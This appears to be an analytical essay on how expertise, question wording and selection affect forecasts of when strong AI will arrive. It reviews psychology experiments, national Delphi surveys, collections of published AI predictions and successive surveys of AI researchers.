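In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand everyday things better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

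According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could make this mistake about AI. If she tried to write down each step between today's systems and strong AI, she would probably find gaps she had not noticed.

It is less clear how a forecaster should then change her date. Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people thought they understood something, and did not ask for forecasts. If she finds that she understands less than she thought, she has a reason to widen her range, which could mean adding probability to early years as well as late ones. Not knowing how engineers will solve a problem doesn't imply that it will take them a long time.

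Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that when people try to explain one thing, they also realize they understand unrelated things less well than they thought. So a forecaster who tried to explain how a zipper works might become less sure of her understanding of AI without having learned anything about AI.

Better understanding could move dates later if the full size of a problem becomes clear only after people have solved parts of it. The blog post *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that this is true of some problems, such as self-driving cars and AGI, so estimates of the remaining work grow as the work proceeds. The argument fits the history of self-driving cars better than that of technology in general. A forecaster who believes it about AI should include the undiscovered work in their current estimate.

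### Details that make success seem likelier

Extra detail can also make an outcome seem more probable. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People usually judge death from "cancer, heart disease or any other natural cause" more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. Listing the alternatives to an outcome, by contrast, lowers its judged probability.

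Forecasters might give a higher probability if asked whether strong AI will arrive by 2040 "through larger language models, brain emulation or any other method" than if asked only whether it will arrive by 2040. They might give a lower one if the question listed a war, a ban and a shortage of chips as reasons for delay. Some of the change could be justified, because a forecaster may have forgotten a route that deserves some probability. But if the list contains nothing new to her, changing her answer is a mistake.

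Listing examples can also lower people's estimate of a probability. Steven Sloman and his co-authors found in 2004 that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. The examples were unusual and weak, and they drew attention away from the common causes. A list of far-fetched routes to strong AI could have the same effect.

More information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated how confident they were. Between the first instalment and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Random guessing would have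 scored 20%.

Oskamp's experiment suggests that a forecaster who reads a lot about AI may narrow her range too much around whatever date she has in mind. The experiment did not involve dates, so it cannot show whether more reading makes predicted dates earlier or later.

A set of experiments from 2010 provides the most direct evidence against the idea that finding obstacles makes people more cautious. Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, asked software developers in three countries to estimate how many hours of work a system would need. Half of them first named only the one or three most important risks, and the other half spent more effort on finding risks. In a fourth experiment, project managers estimated the chance that a conference would succeed. These were the median answers:

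| Participants | What they estimated | Less work on risks | More work on risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | Seminar booking system | 160 hours | 150 hours |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | Same system | 120 hours | 80 hours |
| 50 developers in Poland | Research database | 316 hours | 200 hours |
| 29 project managers in Norway | Chance of a successful conference | 55% | 70% |

In all four experiments, the people who looked harder for risks were more optimistic. Their estimates were also less accurate in the one case with a real figure for comparison. Four companies that had built the research database needed about 700 hours.

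None of the differences in hours was statistically significant on its own. The one-sided p-values were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.09, and combining them by a standard method gives about 0.06. The agreement between the experiments is therefore more persuasive than any one of them. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz had found a similar effect in 2004, when students who listed twelve ways to fail an exam were more optimistic about it than students who listed three.

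Jørgensen offers several explanations. People tend to start with the most serious risk and end with a minor one, which is then fresh in their minds when they make the estimate. In the Polish experiment, 15 developers rated the first risk on their list as highly severe, and only 3 gave that rating to the last one. A long list may also make people feel more in control. He found that developers who had done more work on risks rated their own competence more highly.

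The systems were simple, with no hidden difficulties, and the developers worked fast and estimated straight after listing the risks. Jørgensen expects that discovering an important new risk would make estimates more realistic. He advises estimating the work as if nothing will go wrong, then adding time for each known risk, and then adding more for risks nobody has thought of. With this method, each new risk can only lengthen the estimate. A forecaster could add time for obstacles to strong AI in the same way, provided that every route to it faces them.

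### Hanson's poll and the outside view

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to take the outside view. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a formal version, in which a planner collects similar past projects, finds the spread of their durations or costs, and compares her own project with it. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long such projects have taken and accepting the answer, even if it "sounds hideously long". He limits this advice to projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, and it is hard to say which earlier projects strong AI resembles. Davidson's 11 large scientific and technological efforts are one possible comparison, but a different selection would give a different date.

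Robin Hanson estimated the wait for human-level AI by extrapolating from the past progress that researchers reported in their own subfields. Most of them thought that twenty years had covered less than 10% of the distance to human-level ability, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. Extrapolating from all the answers he collected between 2012 and 2017 gives a wait of 372 years. Müller and Bostrom, who asked directly for a date at about the same time, got a median of 2040.

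Hanson thought that asking experts directly for dates was a poor use of them, because they know far more about the past of their own subfield than about the future of the whole field. In his view, a broadly capable AI would need human-level ability in most subfields, so it would probably take even longer to achieve than human-level ability in a typical subfield. In 2019 he still thought AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

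A larger survey that used the same method, the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, gave a very different result. Researchers estimated how far their subfields had come, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a wait of 36 years from their answers. In that survey, 67% thought progress was speeding up, compared with 44% of those who answered this question for Hanson. If progress was speeding up, extrapolating from the average pace of the past twenty years overestimates the wait.

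In the 2016 survey, the answers of respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield imply a wait of 142 years. Experience may have taught them how hard the work is. But people who have stayed in one subfield for twenty years are also more likely to work in an older one, where progress may have been slower, so the comparison does not show that experience changed anyone's mind.

Hanson's method also relies on the inside view more than it appears to. A researcher can remember what her subfield achieved in twenty years, but she has to imagine how far it still has to go, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that distance. Melanie Mitchell, for example, told Hanson that work on analogical reasoning had covered about 5% of the distance in twenty years. Critics later objected that researchers would now give much higher percentages and that AI systems have since solved many of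 the tasks the early respondents had in mind.

Another objection is that one general method might advance many subfields at once, which would make the past pace of each a poor guide. Hanson treated the subfields as separate steps and thought most of them would probably have to reach human level. The 2016 respondents who answered about machine learning as a whole, instead of a narrow subfield, implied a wait of 32 years.

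Hanson's outside view produced much later dates largely because of its assumptions about the pace of progress and what strong AI requires. Detailed models also depend on such assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's model, for example, estimates when developers could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI system, so its dates depend on judgements about how much computing power they will need.

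### From days to decades

People also underestimate how long their own work will take when it lasts for years. Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to finish in six years but which opened after sixteen, and a Canadian railway that took fourteen years instead of ten. These are famous failures and not a fair sample. They may also have political causes, because people who want approval for a project have a reason to promise an early date.

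Forecasts of strong AI differ from all of these because nobody has a reliable list of the parts of strong AI. A student knows roughly what a thesis consists of, so any part she remembers is work she will have to do. Someone forecasting strong AI may discover obstacles that turn out to be irrelevant and never think of others that matter more. Strong AI also has no deadline, whereas the students who did the computer exercise had one that strongly influenced when they finished.

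People also get more realistic as an outcome approaches, but this correction may come too late to help with distant technologies. Jørgensen and Faugli asked 25 students to predict their exam grades at three points. Early in the semester 16 expected an A or a B, just before the exam 10 did, and just after it only 5 did. Nine students got one of those grades, so the predictions became steadily less optimistic and ended up too pessimistic. The students were learning about their own performance as the exam approached, whereas someone forecasting a technology for 2060 has nothing comparable to learn from for decades.

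The findings on how people judge probabilities probably apply to AI forecasts better than those on how people estimate the time a task will take. Oskamp's judges had no control over the young man's life, and people who estimate causes of death are not planning any work, so their position is similar to that of someone forecasting AI from outside the field. But these experiments show only that the choice of details can change an answer, and we can't use them to work out how many years to add to or subtract from a forecast.

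The sizes of the effects are the part of these findings that applies least well to forecasts of strong AI. The students took 64% longer to finish their theses than they had predicted. That result doesn't justify adding 64% to a forecaster's expected wait for strong AI, which would turn 20 years into 33. The forecaster is not predicting her own work, and in the same set of studies, people who predicted when someone else would finish gave dates that were too late.

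## Whether experts name earlier dates than other people

In national surveys in Germany and Austria, the more people said they knew about a technology, the more optimistic they were about it. If learning about a technology moved its predicted date later, the people who know most about it should instead name the latest dates. For strong AI, the evidence is thinner and mixed. Researchers who work on AGI have named earlier dates than other AI researchers, but in one survey experts on AI and robotics named later dates than lay readers.

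### National technology surveys

In 1992 Germany adopted the questionnaire of Japan's fifth national Delphi survey almost unchanged, according to *Technologieprognosen und Technologiepolitik* (Tichy, 1997). The Japanese list had 1,150 topics. *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany* reports that the German experts judged how important each development was, when between 1995 and 2020 it would be realised, and what might hold it up. They also rated their own expertise.

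Austria designed its own survey, which ended in 1998. In two rounds, it asked 1,127 experts from research, business, government and user groups about nearly 300 innovations, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *delphi austria*. Tichy (2000), in *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft*, explains that the experts rated each innovation's novelty, importance and feasibility on a five-point scale and said whether Austria had a good chance of leading the field within fifteen years. They also rated their own knowledge of each topic, but they did not name dates. An optimist in this survey is therefore someone who gave high ratings, not necessarily someone who expected an early date.

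Gunther Tichy, an Austrian economist, used both surveys to ask whether governments should rely on top specialists or on a broader group. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), he reported that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government, especially about whether an innovation would be realised and whether it could lead its market.

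Tichy's two reasons were that experts are involved in the technologies they judge, and that they underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it. The second reason complicates the idea that knowledge reveals obstacles. A specialist in alloys presumably knows better than anyone why a new alloy cracks in the laboratory, but may know much less about the factories, regulators and customers that can delay it for longer. For strong AI, this ignorance would matter most under definitions that require people to use the technology, not just engineers to build it.

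Calling the difference a bias implies that the less expert respondents were nearer the truth, but comparing the two groups cannot show that. In 2002 most of the outcomes were still unknown, because the Austrian survey looked ahead to about 2013 and the German one to 2020. Brandes (2009) took on the separate task of judging the quality of experts' estimates for Britain in *The UK technology foresight programme*.

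There are other reasons for caution. Tichy concluded that self-rating is a sound way to pick out experts, but a self-assured person might rate both her own knowledge and a technology's prospects highly, without the first causing the second. In 1997 he had complained that governments accepted over-optimistic forecasts from engineers with an interest in the result, so he favoured involvement as an explanation before he tested it. The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, so Tichy's result is weakest for pioneering technologies such as strong AI.

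Tichy's earlier analysis of the Austrian answers supports the idea that involvement matters. Scientists gave above-average marks for novelty, importance and the chance of leading in research. Business people were the most hopeful about commercial use, and the remaining respondents, mostly officials, rated the innovations most highly for desirability. Tichy thought each group was uncritical of its own activity. Knowledge alone would not easily explain why each group was most optimistic about its own part of the work.

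The second round of Germany's 1998 Delphi survey seems to have moderated optimistic forecasts less than might be expected. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) examined the answers on when more than 1,000 developments would be realised. Respondents with more expertise were less willing to move toward the average. In most of the twelve fields, people with little expertise were also less likely to return for the second round, so specialists had more weight in the final figures than in the first.

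Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia. Ratings of a topic's importance shifted systematically between the first and second rounds, and in most cases opinions were more spread out in the second. These ratings measured importance rather than dates, so they don't directly show who names earlier dates. But they are a reason not to assume that a second round removes any bias the specialists started with.

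### Ninety-five published predictions

Much of the evidence on who predicts which dates for strong AI comes from one collection of 257 published predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled it for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature back to 1950. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a human's.

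Stuart Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year. If the forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a survey he took the median expert's answer. Some forecasters had predicted something slightly less than human-level AI, and others something far beyond it. He didn't adjust those dates, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

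The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 95 forecasters' dates, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong first presented the data in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, which puts 40% of the predictions in the 15-to-25-year range, excluding those more than 75 years ahead. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed. These also clustered around twenty years, and most were made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s.

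A cynical explanation is that forecasters favor twenty years because it puts the technology near enough for their work to seem important, but far enough away that they will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer this range. The coding may also have contributed to the cluster. A phrase such as "within forty years" can mean a range or a deadline, and anyone who reads it as a range will record a midpoint of twenty years.

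If forecasters in every decade say twenty years, the predicted date moves one year later each year. A single forecaster who thought strong AI had the same chance of arriving each year, if it hadn't already, would revise her date in the same way without making a mistake. Forecasters who published in 2010 expected about as long a wait as those who published in 1970, although AI researchers had learned a great deal in between. But most of the 95 predictions come from different people, so they don't show that anyone revised a date.

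### Predictions and the forecaster's own death

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect a technology to arrive just before their own death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Applied to AI, the law suggests that forecasters hope the technology will arrive in time to save them from dying.

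To test the law, Sotala estimated each forecaster's remaining life expectancy and compared it with the predicted wait. If the law held, the two figures would nearly match. In Armstrong's blog post, only 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the later paper's larger set, 12 of 55 did (22%).

Some predicted arrival dates would fall near the forecaster's expected death by chance. If the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over sixty years, for example, one in six would fall inside a ten-year window. The observed share is close to that. Armstrong saw a possible tendency for forecasters aged about fifty to predict that AI would arrive just within their lifetimes, but thought it very weak.

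This rules out only the strict version of the law. A thirty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to see it and may well be basing the date on her hopes, but she would count against that version because she also expects to live for decades afterwards.

If forecasters always placed AI at the end of their own lives, as the strict version holds, their dates would hardly change as they aged, because the years in which they expected to die would hardly change. Younger forecasters would also name later dates than older ones, but the 2009 commenter on the Singularity Institute's visiting-fellows post had noticed no such pattern.

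### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known claim was that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. In their count, 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) predicted that strong AI was 16 to 25 years away, and the rest of the two distributions also looked alike. They saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions. One reader of Armstrong's post decided to treat everyone's predictions about AI as uninformative.

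In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published data had columns for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority", but did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there was an error, and Sotala thought that the "expert authority" column was the source of it.

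The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave a date from intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who gave reasons for her date therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. These repeated names made up little more than a tenth of the data, but other people were also misclassified. For example, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was listed as a non-expert.

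So the matching distributions are almost no evidence about the effect of expertise. At most, they suggest that forecasters name similar dates whether or not they give reasons, which is unsurprising when the same person does both on different occasions. This problem doesn't affect the cluster at twenty years or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, because neither depends on who was an expert.

### AGI researchers, other AI researchers and everyone else

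AI Impacts sorted the forecasters in the same collection by what they worked on. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median for the first year in which a forecaster seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not, and its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the size of each group. Armstrong's separate count of how far ahead each group looked includes predictions from before 2000.

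| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date, predictions since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead, all predictions | More than 75 years ahead, all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These results differ greatly from those in the 2012 paper. The median date predicted by AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers, and the median for the remaining forecasters was another fifty years later. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

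The groups are small, though, and the sorting was rough. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, says that a colleague sorted people quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of the field, and probably already knew some of their predictions. The line between a futurist and someone who merely talks about the future was blurry, so a few doubtful cases could account for much of the seventy-year difference between those two groups. The comparison between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more reliable. Of the 13 AGI researchers, 11 (about 85%) were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

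Müller and Bostrom's poll showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with participants in an AGI conference naming dates ten years earlier than the most cited AI authors did. AI Impacts saw little difference between the views of computer scientists and those of other academics in a separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Knowing more about computers in general does not seem to lead people to name earlier dates, as working on AGI does.

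### Dates in print and dates in surveys

These statements probably overrepresent early dates, because someone who thinks strong AI is near has more reason to write about when it will arrive than someone who thinks it is centuries away.

Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s shows how large the effect might be. Michie asked people who worked in or around AI, whether or not they had ever published a forecast. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post that Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf, gives their answers on when machines would reach the level of an adult human:

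| Expected wait | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Of the 63 respondents, 41% expected strong AI to take more than fifty years. The Singularity Institute's collection of published predictions has none from before the 1990s with a date that far off. Someone who followed the subject only in print would have got a badly distorted idea of what researchers thought. The researchers who gave late dates were also more accurate, since fifty years passed without strong AI.

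Part of the difference may come from the form of the question. Sceptics who answered Michie's survey could choose "more than fifty years". In print, sceptics of that period usually argued that AI was impossible, so Wang and Potter had no date to record. Armstrong thinks that the long forecasts which began to appear in the 1990s partly replaced such denials. To check whether the width of Michie's categories had created the difference, Sotala sorted the published predictions into the same five groups. The published dates were still clearly earlier. This is a single data point, as Sotala noted, but it agrees with AI Impacts' view that people who volunteer a prediction expect AI sooner than people chosen more randomly for a survey.

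Selective publication also affects the comparison between groups. If AGI researchers with early dates are especially keen to publish them, the 18-year gap in the collection is larger than the gap between the two groups' beliefs. It could also be smaller than that gap, because AI researchers outside AGI may have even less reason to discuss dates unless they hold an unusual view, and the few who did might be more optimistic than their colleagues.

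The main counterexample to the pattern so far is a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, published in 2018. Experts in AI and robotics named later dates for machines with human-level abilities than his lay readers did, as one would expect if knowledge makes people more cautious. In AI Impacts' data, by contrast, people outside AI named the latest dates of all.

The collection and Walsh's survey may have reached different kinds of non-experts. The six "others" in the collection had all written or said something about AI notable enough for a researcher to find, and some of them may have been critics of the field. Walsh's lay readers had chosen to answer a survey about machines and work, and people who do that might be more excited or more worried about AI than the general public. There is no single lay opinion to compare with the experts' views, so a result for "non-experts" depends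 on where the researcher looked for them.

### Knowledge, selection and involvement

AGI researchers may name early dates because they know more than other people. They work closest to the problem, so if strong AI is near, they would be the first to see it. Grace points out that other AI researchers would then hear some of the news and the public less, which would produce the order in AI Impacts' data. In that case, knowledge would move predicted dates earlier.

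Specialists may not have much knowledge of this kind. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts judge well, and the most important condition is quick feedback on whether they were right, which forecasters of strong AI do not get. Experience in the field does not clearly lead to early dates. In the 2016 survey that asked researchers how far their subfields had come, answers from those with at least twenty years in a subfield implied a much longer wait than answers from the whole sample.

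The second explanation is selection. People who expect strong AI soon are more likely to make it their career, so AGI researchers would name early dates even if they learned nothing from the work. Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection causes none of the gap. It would not have to be extreme to cause all of it. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect AI before the median date of 2051 and half expect it later. For 85% of AGI researchers to come from the first half, its members would need to be between five and six times as likely as the others to choose AGI. That is a strong preference, but a believable one for a field that exists to build strong AI.

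AI Impacts argues that most of the error from selection would be in the predictions of the group that people join. Suppose one AI researcher in ten moves into AGI, and those who move name dates 18 years earlier on average than those who stay. Their dates are then about 16 years earlier than the field's average, while the dates of those who stay are less than two years later than it. Selection is therefore a reason to adjust AGI researchers' dates by a lot and everyone else's by very little, though the adjustment can't be much larger than the gap between the two groups.

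Another possible explanation is wishful involvement, which Tichy proposed for his experts in business. AGI researchers are predicting the outcome of their own work, and the students in Buehler's experiments were too optimistic about their own tasks but not about other people's. Researchers may also want their work to succeed for money, status or the good they think it will do.

Grace tried to distinguish the three explanations by the shape of the distributions of predictions. If AGI researchers suffer from the planning fallacy, their expected waits might all be shorter by the same proportion. If they are a selected group, their predictions should look like the optimistic end of AI researchers' predictions in general. If they have inside knowledge, there might be some dates that no informed person predicts, or their answers might be closer together.

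The planning fallacy, selection and better information fit the data about equally well. If the typical prediction was made in 2006, the median wait was 27 years for AGI researchers and 45 for other AI researchers, or 40% shorter for the AGI researchers. If the planning fallacy shortened every wait by that proportion, a wait of 12 years would become about 7 and a wait of 150 years would become 90. The resulting gaps of 5 and 60 years match those AI Impacts found at the early and late ends. But selection would also make the gap widen, because a field that attracts few pessimists would have few very late predictions. A group with good information might also dismiss very late dates. With 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, the samples are too small to distinguish these explanations.

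Larger samples would smooth the curves but not solve the main problem, which is that a cross-section records what people predict at one time and not how their predictions have changed. For example, people who expect strong AI by 2035 might become AI researchers, while people who expect it by 2060 take other jobs. Over several years the researchers discover how hard the work is, and their median moves to 2045, a larger shift than the passage of time would explain. The others do not change their minds. A survey would now show the experts 15 years earlier than everyone else, and a reader might conclude that learning about AI makes people optimistic, even though it made the researchers less optimistic.

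The opposite mistake is possible if enthusiasts fill the lay sample, because the experts will then look cautious even if their training never changed their dates. Walsh's result is therefore no better evidence that knowledge lengthens timelines than AI Impacts' result is evidence that knowledge shortens them. The experts' average date can also become earlier without any of the remaining experts revising a forecast, because a researcher who comes to think that AGI is a century away may move to another field.

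All three explanations apply to the heads of the leading AI companies, whom Sarma and colleagues count among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. They can see systems that the public cannot, they chose to spend their careers on AGI, and they have a large financial stake in it. Any of these could explain their early dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast. This would deal with the financial interest but could also leave the forecasters with less inside knowledge.

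Comparing answers from the same person would give better evidence. Because the Austrian experts rated their knowledge of each topic separately, a researcher could compare each expert's marks for topics she knew well with her marks for topics she knew slightly. That would remove the effect of a person's general optimism or confidence, though not of her faith in her chosen field. For AI, the most useful data would be the date each researcher expected when she entered the field, alongside her later predictions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but a difference between those groups in any one month has the same three explanations as the gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues. Changes in the same person's answers between surveys do not depend on who chose to become an expert.

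## What AI researchers say when surveyed again

The panel whose median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076 is the closest test of whether AI researchers change their forecasts, but it is small. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match the answers of 49 with those they had given about three years and four months earlier.

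### A slip of fourteen years

The 49 researchers answered the same question both times, with the same definition of HLMI, so a change of wording did not cause the slip. Part of it comes from the passage of time. Over 3.35 years without arrival, a median date slips by about 3.4 years under a constant hazard and by 6.7 years under the uncertain hazard with shape 1. Time alone could produce a 14-year slip only if the shape were about 0.5, at the bottom of the range that Davidson preferred. A forecaster this unsure of the hazard would have given HLMI a nearly 10% chance of arriving between the two surveys.

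AI researchers probably did not expect that. In a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, seven years away, and a 50% chance by 2060. A constant hazard with the same median would put the 10% point about six years away, close to the survey's seven. If the panel's forecast had a similar shape in 2016, the passage of time accounts for three or four years of the slip and leaves about ten unexplained. This is only an illustration, because it treats a group's combined forecast as one person's.

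Those ten years may not mean much, because the median date was sensitive to small changes in the answers. Some of the panel had to give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A median 46 or 57 years away is later than all three dates, so for these people it comes from extrapolating a fitted curve. Under a constant hazard, lowering the 40-year probability from 45% to 38.5% moves the median from 46 years away to 57. Few researchers could justify giving one of those probabilities rather than the other.

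Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the panel as a whole. When they analysed the two question versions separately, people who gave probabilities for fixed years had changed their answers (p = 0.03), but people who named years for fixed probabilities showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). If three years of work had taught researchers that HLMI is harder than they thought, both groups would probably have changed their answers. A single p-value of 0.03 from two tests is also fairly weak evidence.

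The panel also underrepresented researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to name earlier dates. They made up 14% of the 2016 respondents who replied again and 29% of those who did not reply. This could make the panel's dates later in both years, but it would not make the dates move later between surveys unless the people who did not reply also revised their predictions differently.

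Respondents to the 2019 survey gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 nearer milestones. For example, the median date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. The 2019 question was also stricter, asking when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 question asked when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it tried.

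But these earlier dates came from new respondents, not the 49 people in the HLMI panel. Returning respondents showed no significant change on the milestones overall. Of these, the ones who named years for fixed probabilities gave longer timelines than before (p = 0.041), which the stricter wording might explain. So the survey does not show the same researchers becoming more hopeful about the near future and less hopeful about HLMI, although the headline results can give that impression.

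Researchers might not connect their dates for HLMI with their dates for milestones. In the new sample, the two were not significantly correlated. Someone who learns that machines will soon write good novels may therefore not change her date for HLMI.

### New samples from 2016 to 2024

Grace and colleagues avoid the problem of small samples by surveying a new and larger group each time. They contact people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and have kept most of the questions almost identical since 2016. The table gives the combined forecasts of when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, and of the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

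| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The predicted date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Because six years had passed, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the forecast as having become about eight years shorter. Under a constant hazard, the date should have moved six years later if researchers had learned only that HLMI had not yet arrived. The nearly unchanged date suggests that other information had moved it about seven years earlier.

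The predicted dates changed much faster between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In about fifteen months, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for full automation). The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, but it was already too close to move nearly as far.

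From 2016 to 2022, the predicted date for full automation of occupations moved 28 years later, while the date for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, moved one year earlier. Taken alone, the answers about occupations would suggest that researchers were discovering how hard the work was, while those about tasks would suggest that nothing much had changed. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is hard to think of anything researchers might have learned that would justify both changes.

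Predicted dates for narrower goals are also hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, predictions moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, predictions for 15 of the 18 original tasks had moved later. Some of that movement was unavoidable, which makes it weaker evidence that dates are slipping. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought a machine could already do it. In 2016, for example, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the best human players at Angry Birds by about 2020. Anyone who answered in 2022 and did not think this had happened had to name a later date.

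The predicted dates also depend on the statistical method. Fitting curves to people's answers and combining them both require judgement, as Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). For example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave full automation a 50% chance within 100 years, while the combined curve in the table reaches 50% at 120 years.

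AI Impacts has since run a fourth round, in 2024. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a title that describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". This suggests that researchers were still moving their dates earlier, but the announcement gives no median date, so the table stops at 2023.

### Wording that moves dates more than time does

The largest differences in these surveys are between people who answered different versions of a question in the same month. In 2023, forecasts from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years differed by 17 years from those of respondents who named years for fixed probabilities. That is more than the HLMI forecast shifted from any survey to the next. Forecasts for tasks and for occupations differed by 69 years.

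In every survey from 2016 to 2023, researchers found that people expect a longer wait when they give probabilities for fixed years than when they name years for fixed probabilities. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the regression coefficient implies that people who named years expected a wait about 43% shorter. (They report 57% because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) They warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, but the effect appears too regularly across surveys to be chance. They don't know what causes it or which version of the question gives better forecasts.

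Grace and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap between tasks and occupations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before the people asked about occupations gave a date for automating all of them, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an existing job that they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. Similarly, people in the experiments gave longer estimates after a question mentioned the slow parts of a task.

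Grace and colleagues also used Hanson's method of extrapolating from past progress in each respondent's own area, and in 2023 the median projection was 19 years. The survey's estimates of the time until something like human-level AI were therefore 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on the question.

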